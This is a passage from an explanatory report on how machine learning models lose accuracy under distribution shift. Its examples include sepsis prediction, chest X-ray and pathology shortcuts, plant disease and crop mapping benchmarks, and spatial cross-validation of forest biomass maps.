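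These results support Epic's claim that the current model is better, but they do not show that local tuning is the reason. The second version also has a different algorithm and training definition, and no site tested it without tuning. Even after tuning, the threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections that begin before admission than those that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres such as Michigan.

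MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was rare there (1.8% of encounters, compared with 6.4% in Oregon). If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of its alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth, at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The last column of the table concerns patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period, so the researchers excluded these patients. If they are counted as missed cases, the sensitivity at Michigan drops from 60% to 42%. The alerts may also have influenced the outcome they were meant to predict, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the sepsis definition. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the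 new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Different answers from the same model

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on the US government's measure of hospital quality, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The choice of definition changed the AUROC by up to 0.09 for the same model and patients, close to the 0.10 difference among the four health systems in the other study.

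The choice of patients matters even more. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Such patients rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The early Michigan studies included only inpatients, while both 2026 studies also included people sent home from the emergency department. The rise from 0.63 to 0.82 at Michigan therefore overstates the improvement. The comparison of the two versions on the same patients avoids this problem.

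A third choice is whether to judge the model once per patient or at every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both ways in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 with each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 with every score counted separately. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller difference in AUROC but a similar burden of false alarms. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to find one case, depending on the site.

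The difference between AUROCs from two hospitals measures a shift only if both were calculated with the same definition, patient selection and counting rule. Studies can reasonably differ in these choices. For example, a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the result per prediction, while a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch may prefer the result per patient.

### How typical is the loss?

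The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 at Michigan is large compared with most published results. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict death, sepsis, kidney failure and other acute problems in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had played no part in building it, though the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% by the end of the review period. AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

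The average hides this spread partly because the statistical model gives little influence to extreme values, so −0.037 describes a typical study and not the risk of a disaster. When a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that scored best at the original hospital. This tends to exaggerate the drop, because the best of several scores is usually a little lucky and would tend to fall on any new data, even without a shift. But the estimate may understate the drop in other settings. Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two public US databases, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used nothing else. Moving a model between two well-prepared American research databases may be easier than installing it in an ordinary hospital abroad.

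Some models lose little or no performance when they move to a new hospital. Duke Health in North Carolina developed a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021, the AUROC at the four sites ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the hospital that built it.

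The Sepsis Watch study is weaker evidence that the model is more robust than Epic's. Emergency departments see many patients who are plainly not septic, which raises the AUROC, and Epic's second version also does best there. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The area under the precision-recall curve for Sepsis Watch was only 0.177 to 0.252, so a high AUROC again came with many false alarms. The study was also not fully independent, because its preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, was written mainly by researchers from Duke and from a company, Cohere Med.

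### Chest X-rays

The standard example of a shortcut in medical imaging comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from these two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others, and a network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. Much of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

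During the COVID-19 pandemic, rushed researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so every difference between the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. The networks responded to features such as the left and right markers on the X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders.

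Both studies used networks that are now old, but their main lesson is about the data. The markers would also help a larger network make predictions if it were trained on the same two collections.

### Pathology foundation models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and a scanner turns into digital images. Laboratories use different chemicals and procedures, and scanners produce images that differ in colour and sharpness, so each medical centre's images look recognisably different. These differences probably explain much of the drop in accuracy when the tumour-detection networks in WILDS were tested on images from a new hospital.

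Foundation models, which were supposed to help, are large networks that developers pretrain on tissue images from many sources, usually without diagnoses. The network converts each small image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Users then train a much smaller model on the embeddings for a specific task, such as telling cancer types apart. If the embeddings contain information about the medical centre an image came from as well as the tissue, every model built on them can use the centre as a shortcut.

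De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to measure this. They take an image, find the k images with the most similar embeddings, and count how many of these neighbours show the same biological class and how many come from the same centre. Adding up the counts over all images gives

R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre).

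A value above 1 means that biology shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Suppose that a slide of lung cancer has these 50 nearest neighbours:

| | Same centre | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 30 | 8 |
| Other cancer type | 10 | 2 |

The index is (30 + 8)/(30 + 10) = 0.95. Yet a model that gives the slide the most common label among its neighbours would be right, with 38 votes out of 50, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no problem. Now suppose that the training data contain no slides of this cancer type from this centre, as happens when a hospital starts sending a kind of case it has not contributed before. The 30 neighbours in the first cell disappear, and among the remaining 20 the wrong labels outnumber the right one by 12 to 8, so the centre's signature outweighs the biology.

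Those 30 neighbours say nothing about which influence is stronger, because they match on both counts. PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, leaves them out. Its version of the index is

R = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same class from other centres and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. In the example, this is 8/(8 + 10) = 0.44. The scale runs from 0, where only the centre matters, to 1, where only biology does. The two versions always agree on which influence is stronger, since the first exceeds 1 exactly when the second exceeds 0.5. Both require data in which each class comes from several centres in similar numbers. If one centre supplied nearly all the lung cancers, most neighbours of the same class would also come from the same centre, even in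 a perfect embedding.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten publicly available models. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre, and only one had an index above 1, by a small margin. The centre of origin was easier to predict from the embeddings than the tissue or the cancer type. When classifiers built on the embeddings made mistakes, the cause was typically images of other cancer types from the same centre, as in the example.

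PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 models, using four datasets that cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Every model had the problem, but its severity varied considerably. Kömen and colleagues also showed that weak robustness can lead to serious diagnostic errors in models built on the embeddings. They tried to correct the fault without retraining the foundation models, either by adjusting the colours of each image to a common standard before the model receives it, or by adjusting the embeddings afterwards to remove systematic differences between centres. Combining such corrections with a more robust foundation model considerably reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

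Correcting embeddings is difficult partly because the correction can remove real differences in disease along with technical ones. Suppose that one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, and that 80% of the slides from centre A and 20% of those from centre B contain cancer. If a correction subtracts each centre's average (0.8 for A and 0.2 for B), a cancer slide from A gets the value 0.2 and a healthy slide from B gets −0.2. The difference between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Supplying the diagnoses would prevent this for old slides, but new slides have not been diagnosed yet.

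Fine-tuning the foundation model itself can avoid the confusion if the training images differ only in how they were made. For example, developers can scan the same piece of tissue on two machines and train the network to produce the same embedding for both images. Any difference between the two images must be technical, so removing it loses no biological information. However, the method corrects only the differences that the pairs contain. The network cannot learn to correct for another laboratory's stain from two scans of one stained slide, and its embeddings may still carry the signature of a scanner that was not used for the training pairs.

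## What has happened in agriculture?

In agriculture, machine learning models identify plant diseases in photographs, count wheat ears, map crops from satellite images and forecast harvests. Holzinger and colleagues warn that even small disturbances can dramatically affect such models' results. The best-documented failures follow larger changes, such as a different camera, country or year. The evidence for these failures comes mainly from benchmarks, which are collections of images with known answers, rather than from use on farms.

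### Plant diseases on a plain background

PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,300 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. Each photograph belongs to one of 38 classes, such as potato with late blight or healthy soybean. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained neural networks on this collection. The best network named the right crop and condition for 99.35% of held-out photographs. They also gathered two sets of pictures, 240 in total, from online sources such as agricultural advice services. Accuracy on both sets was about 31%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

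The 31% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 40%, because the larger set had only 121 pictures. Mohanty and colleagues also appear to have reported the best network for each set, which biases the accuracy upwards. However, farmers usually know what they are growing. When the networks only had to choose between the conditions of a known crop, accuracy was 48% on one set and 55% on the other, though guessing would have scored 23% and 31%.

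The PlantVillage photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and used a single camera. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) tested whether the disease can be identified from the background alone. Noyan reduced every photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, and trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on these pixels. It identified the class in 49.0% of test photographs. The same procedure on handwritten digits, whose backgrounds are uniform, gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

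The light and the background colour must therefore have differed between classes, perhaps because the photographers worked through one disease at a time. Part of the 49% may come from leakage, as with the brain scans, because many leaves in PlantVillage were photographed several times and Noyan split the photographs at random. Mohanty and colleagues knew which photographs showed the same leaf for about three quarters of the collection, and had kept those on the same side of the split.

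Removing the background may not solve the problem, because lighting and focus also affect the image of the leaf. Noyan found that the blur of the leaf alone predicted the class in 10.0% of cases. He compares this with 2.6% for guessing, but the result is weaker than it looks, because the classes differ widely in size and a model that always named the largest one would also beat 2.6%. Mohanty and colleagues had cut the leaves out of their backgrounds and corrected strong colour casts, and their best network still scored above 99% on held-out photographs. A network can therefore do well within PlantVillage without the background, but ordinary training does not stop it from using the background when it is there.

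A model that relies on the background faces concept shift in the field, where the background no longer indicates the disease. It also faces covariate shift, because field photographs contain soil, stems, shadows and overlapping leaves that PlantVillage lacks.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tried to reduce dependence on the background by training a network on a mixture of original photographs, leaves on black and leaves on random backgrounds. They used a 15-class subset of PlantVillage. The retrained network still classified 23.6% of the test photographs correctly from the background alone, compared with about 16% for always naming the largest class. Some of the difference probably comes from the outline of the leaf, which stays visible after masking. Molhi and colleagues report no background-only result for the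 network before retraining and did not test the retrained network on field photographs, so their experiment does not show that the method helps farmers.

### Field photographs and foundation models

*PlantDoc*, a collection of about 2,600 pictures from natural settings, is the usual test of performance in field conditions. *A100* (2026) reports that its foundation model for plant images scored 99.96% accuracy on PlantVillage and 64.89% on PlantDoc. A comparison model pretrained on ordinary photographs reached 60.59% on PlantDoc. These are the developers' own figures, and they apparently trained the model further on part of each collection before testing it on the rest. If so, the 35-point gap reflects PlantDoc's harder pictures and fewer training examples, rather than the accuracy lost when a model trained on one collection is tested on the other.

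Measuring the shift requires training on one collection and testing on the same classes in the other. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) builds such a test from the 21 classes that PlantVillage and PlantDoc share, and checks that no picture appears in both.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) compares performance within and across three collections of rice leaf photographs, one from a studio with a white background and two from fields. Networks had an average macro F1 of 0.72 when tested on the collection they were trained on and 0.44 when tested on a different one. A simple classifier trained on embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose foundation model for images, did little better, scoring 0.72 and 0.45 respectively.

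These numbers probably understate the loss, because tests on a different collection covered only the two or three classes that both collections contain, while tests within a collection covered all its classes. Four of the six transfers had two classes and the other two had three, so if the classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.44 on average, which is about what the transferred networks scored.

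Paul also tried to find the cause. Blanking out everything except the leaf raised the average by 0.07, but this could be chance (p = 0.06). Training on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies also raised it by 0.07, a statistically significant gain. However, Paul lists the same alterations for the ordinary training, so it is unclear what produced the gain. The collections also contain the diseases in different proportions, so there is label shift as well as a change in how the photographs look.

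Researchers disagree about the role of the background in these failures. *TinyCNN* (2026) used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. When a network trained on PlantVillage failed on PlantDoc, the most influential parts had moved from the leaf to its surroundings. Paul applied Grad-CAM to 12 rice photographs and found that areas near the image border had no more influence on wrong predictions than on correct ones, but 12 photographs are too few to settle the question.

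The type of model may also matter. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025), convolutional networks, the older design, were less robust on field images than vision transformers. The most promising model was CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions, which can match a photograph to a written description of a disease. CLIP needs no training on labelled leaves, so it cannot learn which PlantVillage background goes with which disease. But Paul's result with DINOv2, also a vision transformer, suggests that the design offers little protection when the final classifier is trained on a single collection.

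### Wheat ears on other continents

The Global Wheat data in WILDS contain 6,515 overhead photographs of wheat fields in 12 countries, with a box drawn around every ear. They come from 47 sessions, each with its own place, time and camera. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on 18 sessions from five European countries and tested it on 21 sessions from Australia and North America. For each session, they calculated accuracy by dividing the number of ears found by the sum of ears found, ears missed and false detections. They then averaged accuracy over the sessions. A detector that finds 80 of 100 ears and marks 20 other things as ears has an accuracy of 80/120 = 67%.

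The detector trained on European photographs was 77.1% accurate on new photographs from the European sessions and 51.2% accurate on those from other continents. Koh and colleagues then made the mixed-training comparison described earlier, training a second detector with half of the test photographs from the other continents in place of some of the European ones. On the other half, the second detector reached 63.3% and the European one 49.6%, so the shift explains 13.7 points, about half of the drop. The second detector had trained on photographs from the same fields and days as those it was tested on, so data from elsewhere in the same country might help less.

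The gap between the two detectors varied widely around that average. It was 1 point in Saskatoon, Canada, and 31 points in one session in Maricopa, Arizona, where the European detector's accuracy was only 18%. The photographs from Maricopa have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the ears, so even the second detector reached only 49% there.

Growth stage does not seem to be the main cause of the gap. Four sessions in Manhattan, Kansas, ranged from just after flowering to ripening, and the gap was 20 to 24 points in each. However, the European training data included all these stages, so the test does not show what happens at a stage missing from the training data.

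This is mainly covariate shift, because the definition of an ear of wheat is the same everywhere but variety, light, camera and planting density change the images. The photographs come from real fields, though research institutes took them for a benchmark. The results do not measure how much the errors would cost a breeder or farmer.

### Crop maps in another year

Governments use crop maps for statistics, subsidies and environmental monitoring. A single satellite image rarely identifies a crop, so models use a series of images and distinguish crops partly by when they turn green and ripen. These dates depend on temperature. Agronomists therefore add up growing degree days, which for each day are

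max(0, (highest temperature + lowest temperature)/2 − base temperature).

Suppose a crop reaches a certain stage after 600 degree days, counted from 1 January with a base of 0 °C. If the days average 5 °C, this takes 120 days, until the end of April. At 6 °C, it takes 100 days, until about 10 April. For a model trained on calendar dates in the cooler year, images from the warmer year show the crop almost three weeks ahead of schedule. The same greenness on the same date may now indicate a different crop, which is concept shift.

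Using the model in a warmer region, or one where farmers plant earlier, has a similar effect. Clouds also block the satellite's view on different dates in each place and year. Farmers elsewhere may grow the crops in different proportions, which adds label shift. Developers could retrain the model with records from the new season, but these are often unavailable when the map is needed.

Turkoglu, Ledain and colleagues (2025), in *T3S*, tested a remedy on Swiss data with 50 crop types. Their network uses about 24 images per season. To choose them, they divide the season's total degree days into 24 equal intervals and take the least cloudy image from each. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of images spaced evenly over the calendar and of the least cloudy image from each of 24 equal calendar periods.

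| Training year | Test year | Evenly spaced | Least cloudy, by calendar | Least cloudy, by degree days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| 2021 | 2023 | 71.4% | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| 2022 | 2021 | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 72.1% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| 2023 | 2021 | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

In every row, avoiding clouds accounts for more of the gain than counting degree days. The year 2021 was cool and wet, while 2022 and 2023 were the two warmest on record at the time. Degree days added 2.2 and 3.0 points when a network trained on 2021 was applied to a warm year, and only 0.8 points between the two warm years. This fits the explanation, although degree days also added only 0.5 points when a network trained on 2022 was applied to the cool year 2021.

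Accuracy mostly reflects performance on common crops. A stricter measure divides the area that both the map and the records assign to a crop by the area that either assigns to it, then averages this ratio over all crops. From 2021 to 2022, the average was only 21.6%, even with degree days.

*SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to the 2019 to 2025 seasons. It tested networks on each year from 2021 onwards in turn, after training them on five other years. The best network, TSViT, had an average overlap of 48.1%. Its lowest overlap was 44.6% in 2024, when a warm winter had produced 53% more degree days than usual by 1 April.

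Choosing images by degree days helped much less here. It raised TSViT's overlap from 36.0% to 37.4% but did not improve that of U-TAE, the network in the table above, perhaps because five years of training data already include enough early and late springs. Adding each image's accumulated degree days as an input raised TSViT's overlap much more, from 37.4% to 48.1%, but U-TAE's by only about one point. In the earlier study, the same kind of input reduced U-TAE's accuracy from 72.1% to 63.9% when the network was trained on 2022 and tested on 2023, so a single training year may be too little for a network to learn how to use this input.

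Even with degree days, 2024 remained the worst year, so temperature explains only part of the problem. Galileo, a foundation model pretrained on large archives of satellite data, did not solve it either. Its overlap was 30.4% after fine-tuning on the Swiss images and at most 20.6% without fine-tuning.

The Swiss benchmark resembles practical use because its labels come from the country's agricultural reporting system. But farmers declare the crop they intend to grow, which may differ from what they harvest. The same fields appear in every year, so the test does not cover new regions, although Turkoglu and colleagues report that their method also helps with transfer between Denmark and France. For every test year except 2025, the training data include later seasons, which a real user would not have.

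### Harvest forecasts in extreme years

A drought or heatwave can take a yield model beyond anything in its training data, and yields there can fall faster than they did within the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that maize yields 9 tonnes per hectare in summers averaging up to 20 °C, loses half a tonne for each degree from 20 to 22 °C, and loses 1.5 tonnes for each further degree. The hottest summer in the training data averaged 22 °C, with a yield of 8 tonnes. In a summer averaging 24 °C, the yield drops to 5 tonnes.

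A random forest forecasts by averaging past yields, so it cannot forecast less than 8 tonnes. A model that continues the slope between 20 and 22 °C forecasts 7 tonnes. The temperature here is outside the range of the training data, which is a form of covariate shift. If farmers respond to the heat with irrigation or a different variety, the relationship between temperature and yield also changes, which is concept shift.

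Adding more fields from the same region helps little, because they share the same weather. Suppose the training data contain 50 fields over 20 years, and yields in the same year have a correlation of 0.6. By the earlier formula for slices of one patient's brain, these 1,000 yields carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

The average error can also hide the failure. If a forecast is wrong by 0.4 tonnes in 19 ordinary years and by 3 tonnes in one drought year, its average error is only 0.53 tonnes. Developers can assess the risk better by training the model without any of the hottest and driest years, then reporting its errors for those years separately. If they remove only one such year at a time, the model still learns from the others what a bad harvest looks like.

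## What has happened in forestry?

Foresters and ecologists use machine learning to estimate how much wood and carbon a forest holds, how tall its trees are and which species grow in it. Measuring trees on the ground is slow and expensive, so they train a model on a limited number of plots and apply it to satellite data for a whole region. Most of the resulting map covers places that nobody has measured, and researchers disagree sharply about how to judge its accuracy there.

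### Biomass maps of central Africa

Aboveground biomass is the dry weight of a forest's trees, excluding their roots, usually given in tonnes per hectare. Two widely used maps of tropical biomass, published in 2011 and 2012, had good test results but show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. To find out why, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues built a similar model in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They used an unusually large set of field data, covering 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots in logging concessions in five countries. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and kept 28,225 squares with enough plots and stable forest cover. They then used a random forest to estimate each square's biomass from 36 variables, nine from the MODIS satellite sensors and 27 describing climate, terrain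 and soil.

They tested the model by cross-validation, which divides the data into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The table compares random folds with folds made of neighbouring squares. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
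| 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

In a third test, they held out one square at a time and removed all training squares within a chosen radius of it. R² was 0.50 when no training squares were removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

One reason for the poor result is that satellite signals saturate, changing less and less as a forest grows denser. If the signal were 1 − e^(−B/50), where B is the biomass in tonnes per hectare, it would rise from 0.63 to 0.86 between 50 and 100 tonnes, but by only 0.002 between 300 and 500 tonnes, which a small amount of sensor noise would hide. Ploton and colleagues put the saturation point for MODIS at around 100 tonnes per hectare, while the forests in their data averaged 296.

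The field data also have errors. Biomass estimates for single plots were off by about 15% on average, and four half-hectare plots typically represented a 100-hectare square. These errors lower the R² that any model can reach, but they affect both kinds of test, so they do not explain the gap between 0.53 and 0.14.

### Spatial autocorrelation

Places close to each other tend to have similar forests, a pattern known as spatial autocorrelation. Let ρ(h) be the correlation between the biomass of two squares at a distance h. If someone knows the regional average m and the biomass z of a single square at that distance, the best linear estimate for a new square is

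m + ρ(h) · (z − m),

and the R² of this estimate is ρ(h)². Suppose the correlation is 0.7 at 2 km, 0.4 at 50 km and 0.1 at 100 km. The estimate then has an R² of 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01. These correlations are invented, but they show that copying one neighbour, without any satellite or climate data, can produce the same decline that Ploton and colleagues measured. In their data, biomass remained correlated up to about 120 km.

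A random split leaves most test squares with close neighbours in the training data, much as it put slices of one patient's brain in both sets. A model that copies the values of nearby training squares will therefore score well.

The random forest did not receive the squares' coordinates, but it could infer them. Climate and terrain vary smoothly over hundreds of kilometres, so the combination of 36 variables almost identifies a place. When Ploton and colleagues trained a model to predict the coordinates from these variables, it was typically off by only about 25 km. A decision tree that splits the data by rainfall, temperature and elevation can thus group neighbouring squares and predict each group's average. A second biomass model, which used only the coordinates, was about as accurate as the original at every buffer distance. The original model used location as a shortcut, which stopped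 working where there were no plots nearby.

Modellers often check for a spatial pattern in a model's errors, but that check would have missed the problem here. Under random cross-validation the errors showed no spatial pattern, because the model's predictions already included it.

The result applies to the variables in this model. Ploton and colleagues used ten-year averages of the satellite data, and they acknowledge that seasonal changes in the signal might contain more information about biomass. They suspect that the 2011 and 2012 maps have the same flaw but could not test this because the mapmakers had not released their reference data.

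### Is spatial cross-validation too pessimistic?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that users of a map want to know its average error over the whole area, including the parts close to a plot. Spatial cross-validation separates training and test data by long distances, so it tests only predictions far from any training data. It also removes whole environments from the training data, so the model extrapolates more often than it does when making the map.

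They demonstrated this in a part of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated the 2012 biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error at every location. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest with 28 variables and compared its real error with the estimates from different tests. Random folds estimated the error with almost no bias when the training squares were placed randomly or at regular intervals, but underestimated it when the squares were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in all three arrangements, the buffer method severely.

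The distances explain much of this. With 500 random points in an area of that size, the model typically had to predict biomass about 28 km from the nearest point. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, so the test measured performance at more than twelve times that distance. The biomass map used as the truth came from a model based on satellite data, so it may have been easier to predict than a real forest. This matters little for comparing the tests, because each was judged against the same known error.

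Wadoux and colleagues recommend checking the map at new locations chosen by probability sampling, a random procedure that gives every location in the area a known, non-zero chance of selection. If every location has the same chance, the average squared error at the sampled locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's average squared error. This holds however strongly neighbouring forests resemble each other, because the sample includes places near training plots in about the same proportion as the map does.

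Such a sample is hard to get because field crews would have to reach random points in remote forest. In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) find it hard to imagine that anyone will ever do this worldwide. The global maps they discuss rely on merged databases, with most of the data from Europe and North America.

The plots in central Africa were also clustered, with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues agree that random folds overestimate accuracy when plots are clustered. Their objection about extrapolation applies only partly to Ploton and colleagues' buffer test, which left out test squares with conditions outside the range of the remaining training data. The R² of 0.53 is a reasonable estimate for unmeasured squares among the plots, and the value near zero is a reasonable estimate for places more than 100 km from the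 plots. The average for the whole map lies between the two, depending on how much of the forest is far from a plot.

### Matching the test to the map

A compromise is to make the held-out plots as hard to predict as the locations on the map. The mapmaker measures the distance from every location on the map to its nearest training plot, then chooses folds so that the distances from held-out plots to their nearest remaining plots have a similar distribution. If half the map lies within 5 km of a plot and the other half is about 60 km away, roughly half of the held-out plots should be within 5 km of a training plot and the rest about 60 km from the nearest one.

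Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with this method and two more arrangements of training points. One left parts of the area unsampled, and the other put all training points in a different region from the one to be mapped. Distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the last, where all forms of cross-validation were too optimistic. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

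The choice of test can also affect which model a developer chooses. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) mapped the number of plant species in South America in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*. With all 11 predictors, R² was 0.71 under random folds and 0.47 under distance-matched ones. Reducing the model to five predictors raised the distance-matched R² to 0.52 but left the random-fold R² at 0.71, so a developer who relied on random folds would have seen no gain from simplifying it. The improvement to 0.52 is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used the distance-matched folds to choose the predictors.

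| What the user wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the map | Check locations from a probability sample |
| The same, without such a sample, from evenly spread plots | Random folds |
| The same, from clustered plots | Distance-matched folds |
| Accuracy in a distant region without plots | Widely separated folds, which may still be too optimistic |

Matching validation distances to prediction distances works only if some plots are far enough apart. If all plots come from one cluster, no choice of folds can simulate a prediction 500 km away. A few clusters provide the necessary distances but, as Meyer and Pebesma point out, little independent information.

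### The area of applicability

Mapmakers can also leave blank the places that are unlike those in a model's training data. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021), Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the part of a map where the training data cover the conditions and the cross-validation result should hold. They identify this area by calculating a dissimilarity index for each location.

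1. Subtract each predictor's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that rainfall in millimetres and elevation in metres are comparable.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point in these weighted predictors. This is a difference in conditions and has nothing to do with kilometres.
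4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

Suppose a location differs from its nearest training point by 1.5 standard deviations in rainfall and 2 in elevation, and the variables' importance weights are 2 and 0.5, respectively. The weighted differences are 3 and 1, so the distance is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. If the average distance between training points is 2.5, the index is 3.16 / 2.5 = 1.26. An index of 0 means that a training point has exactly the same conditions as the location.

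The threshold comes from cross-validation. For each training point, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index using only training points from other folds, because the reported accuracy is based on these comparisons. They discard outliers, which are values above the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and use the largest remaining value as the threshold. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, values above 0.7 are outliers, so the threshold is at most 0.7 and the location in the example would be outside the area of applicability.

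In an earlier version of the article, which used the 95th percentile as the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) created an artificial map of Europe with values from 0 to 1 and trained a model on 50 clusters of ten points. The area of applicability depended on the folds. Random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was close to the true error in its own area, but it would be a mistake to report the error from random folds for the whole map.

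The index has several blind spots:

- It uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift. Two forests may have the same climate and the same satellite signal but different biomass, for example because loggers removed the largest trees from one of them.
- Saturation makes this worse. If forests of 300 and 500 tonnes look the same to the satellite, the index treats one as a good match for the other.
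- A single training point with similar conditions is enough for a low index, even if that point is unusual or wrongly measured. Meyer, Milà and colleagues therefore added a count of the training points within the threshold.
- A high index shows that nobody has tested the model under such conditions. The prediction may still be correct.

The simulations also favour the method, because the artificial values depended entirely on the predictors. Where the predictors explain little, as in central Africa, unfamiliar conditions are only one of several sources of error.

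### Other forest types, regions and sensors

Biomass maps can consistently overestimate or underestimate in a new forest type. *Improving aboveground biomass maps of tropical dry forests* (2020) compared two existing maps with field plots in a tropical dry forest. Their R² was 0.32 and 0.17, and they underestimated biomass by an average of 50 and 40 tonnes per hectare. A new map made for the area reached an R² of 0.44 with almost no average error. The comparison favours the new map because it was made for that area, but such underestimates are a serious problem when adding up a region's carbon because they do not cancel out over many locations.

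Models for canopy height, tree species and single crowns also face distribution shift. A model that estimates height from an ordinary aerial or satellite image has to infer it from cues such as texture, crown size and shadow. On flat ground, a 20-metre tree casts a shadow of 11.5 metres when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and 34.6 metres when it is at 30 degrees. A model that had learned to estimate height from shadows under the higher sun would put the tree with the longer shadow at 60 metres. Training on images from many dates and latitudes reduces this risk. The relation between crown size and height also differs between species, which is concept shift if the model cannot tell the species apart.

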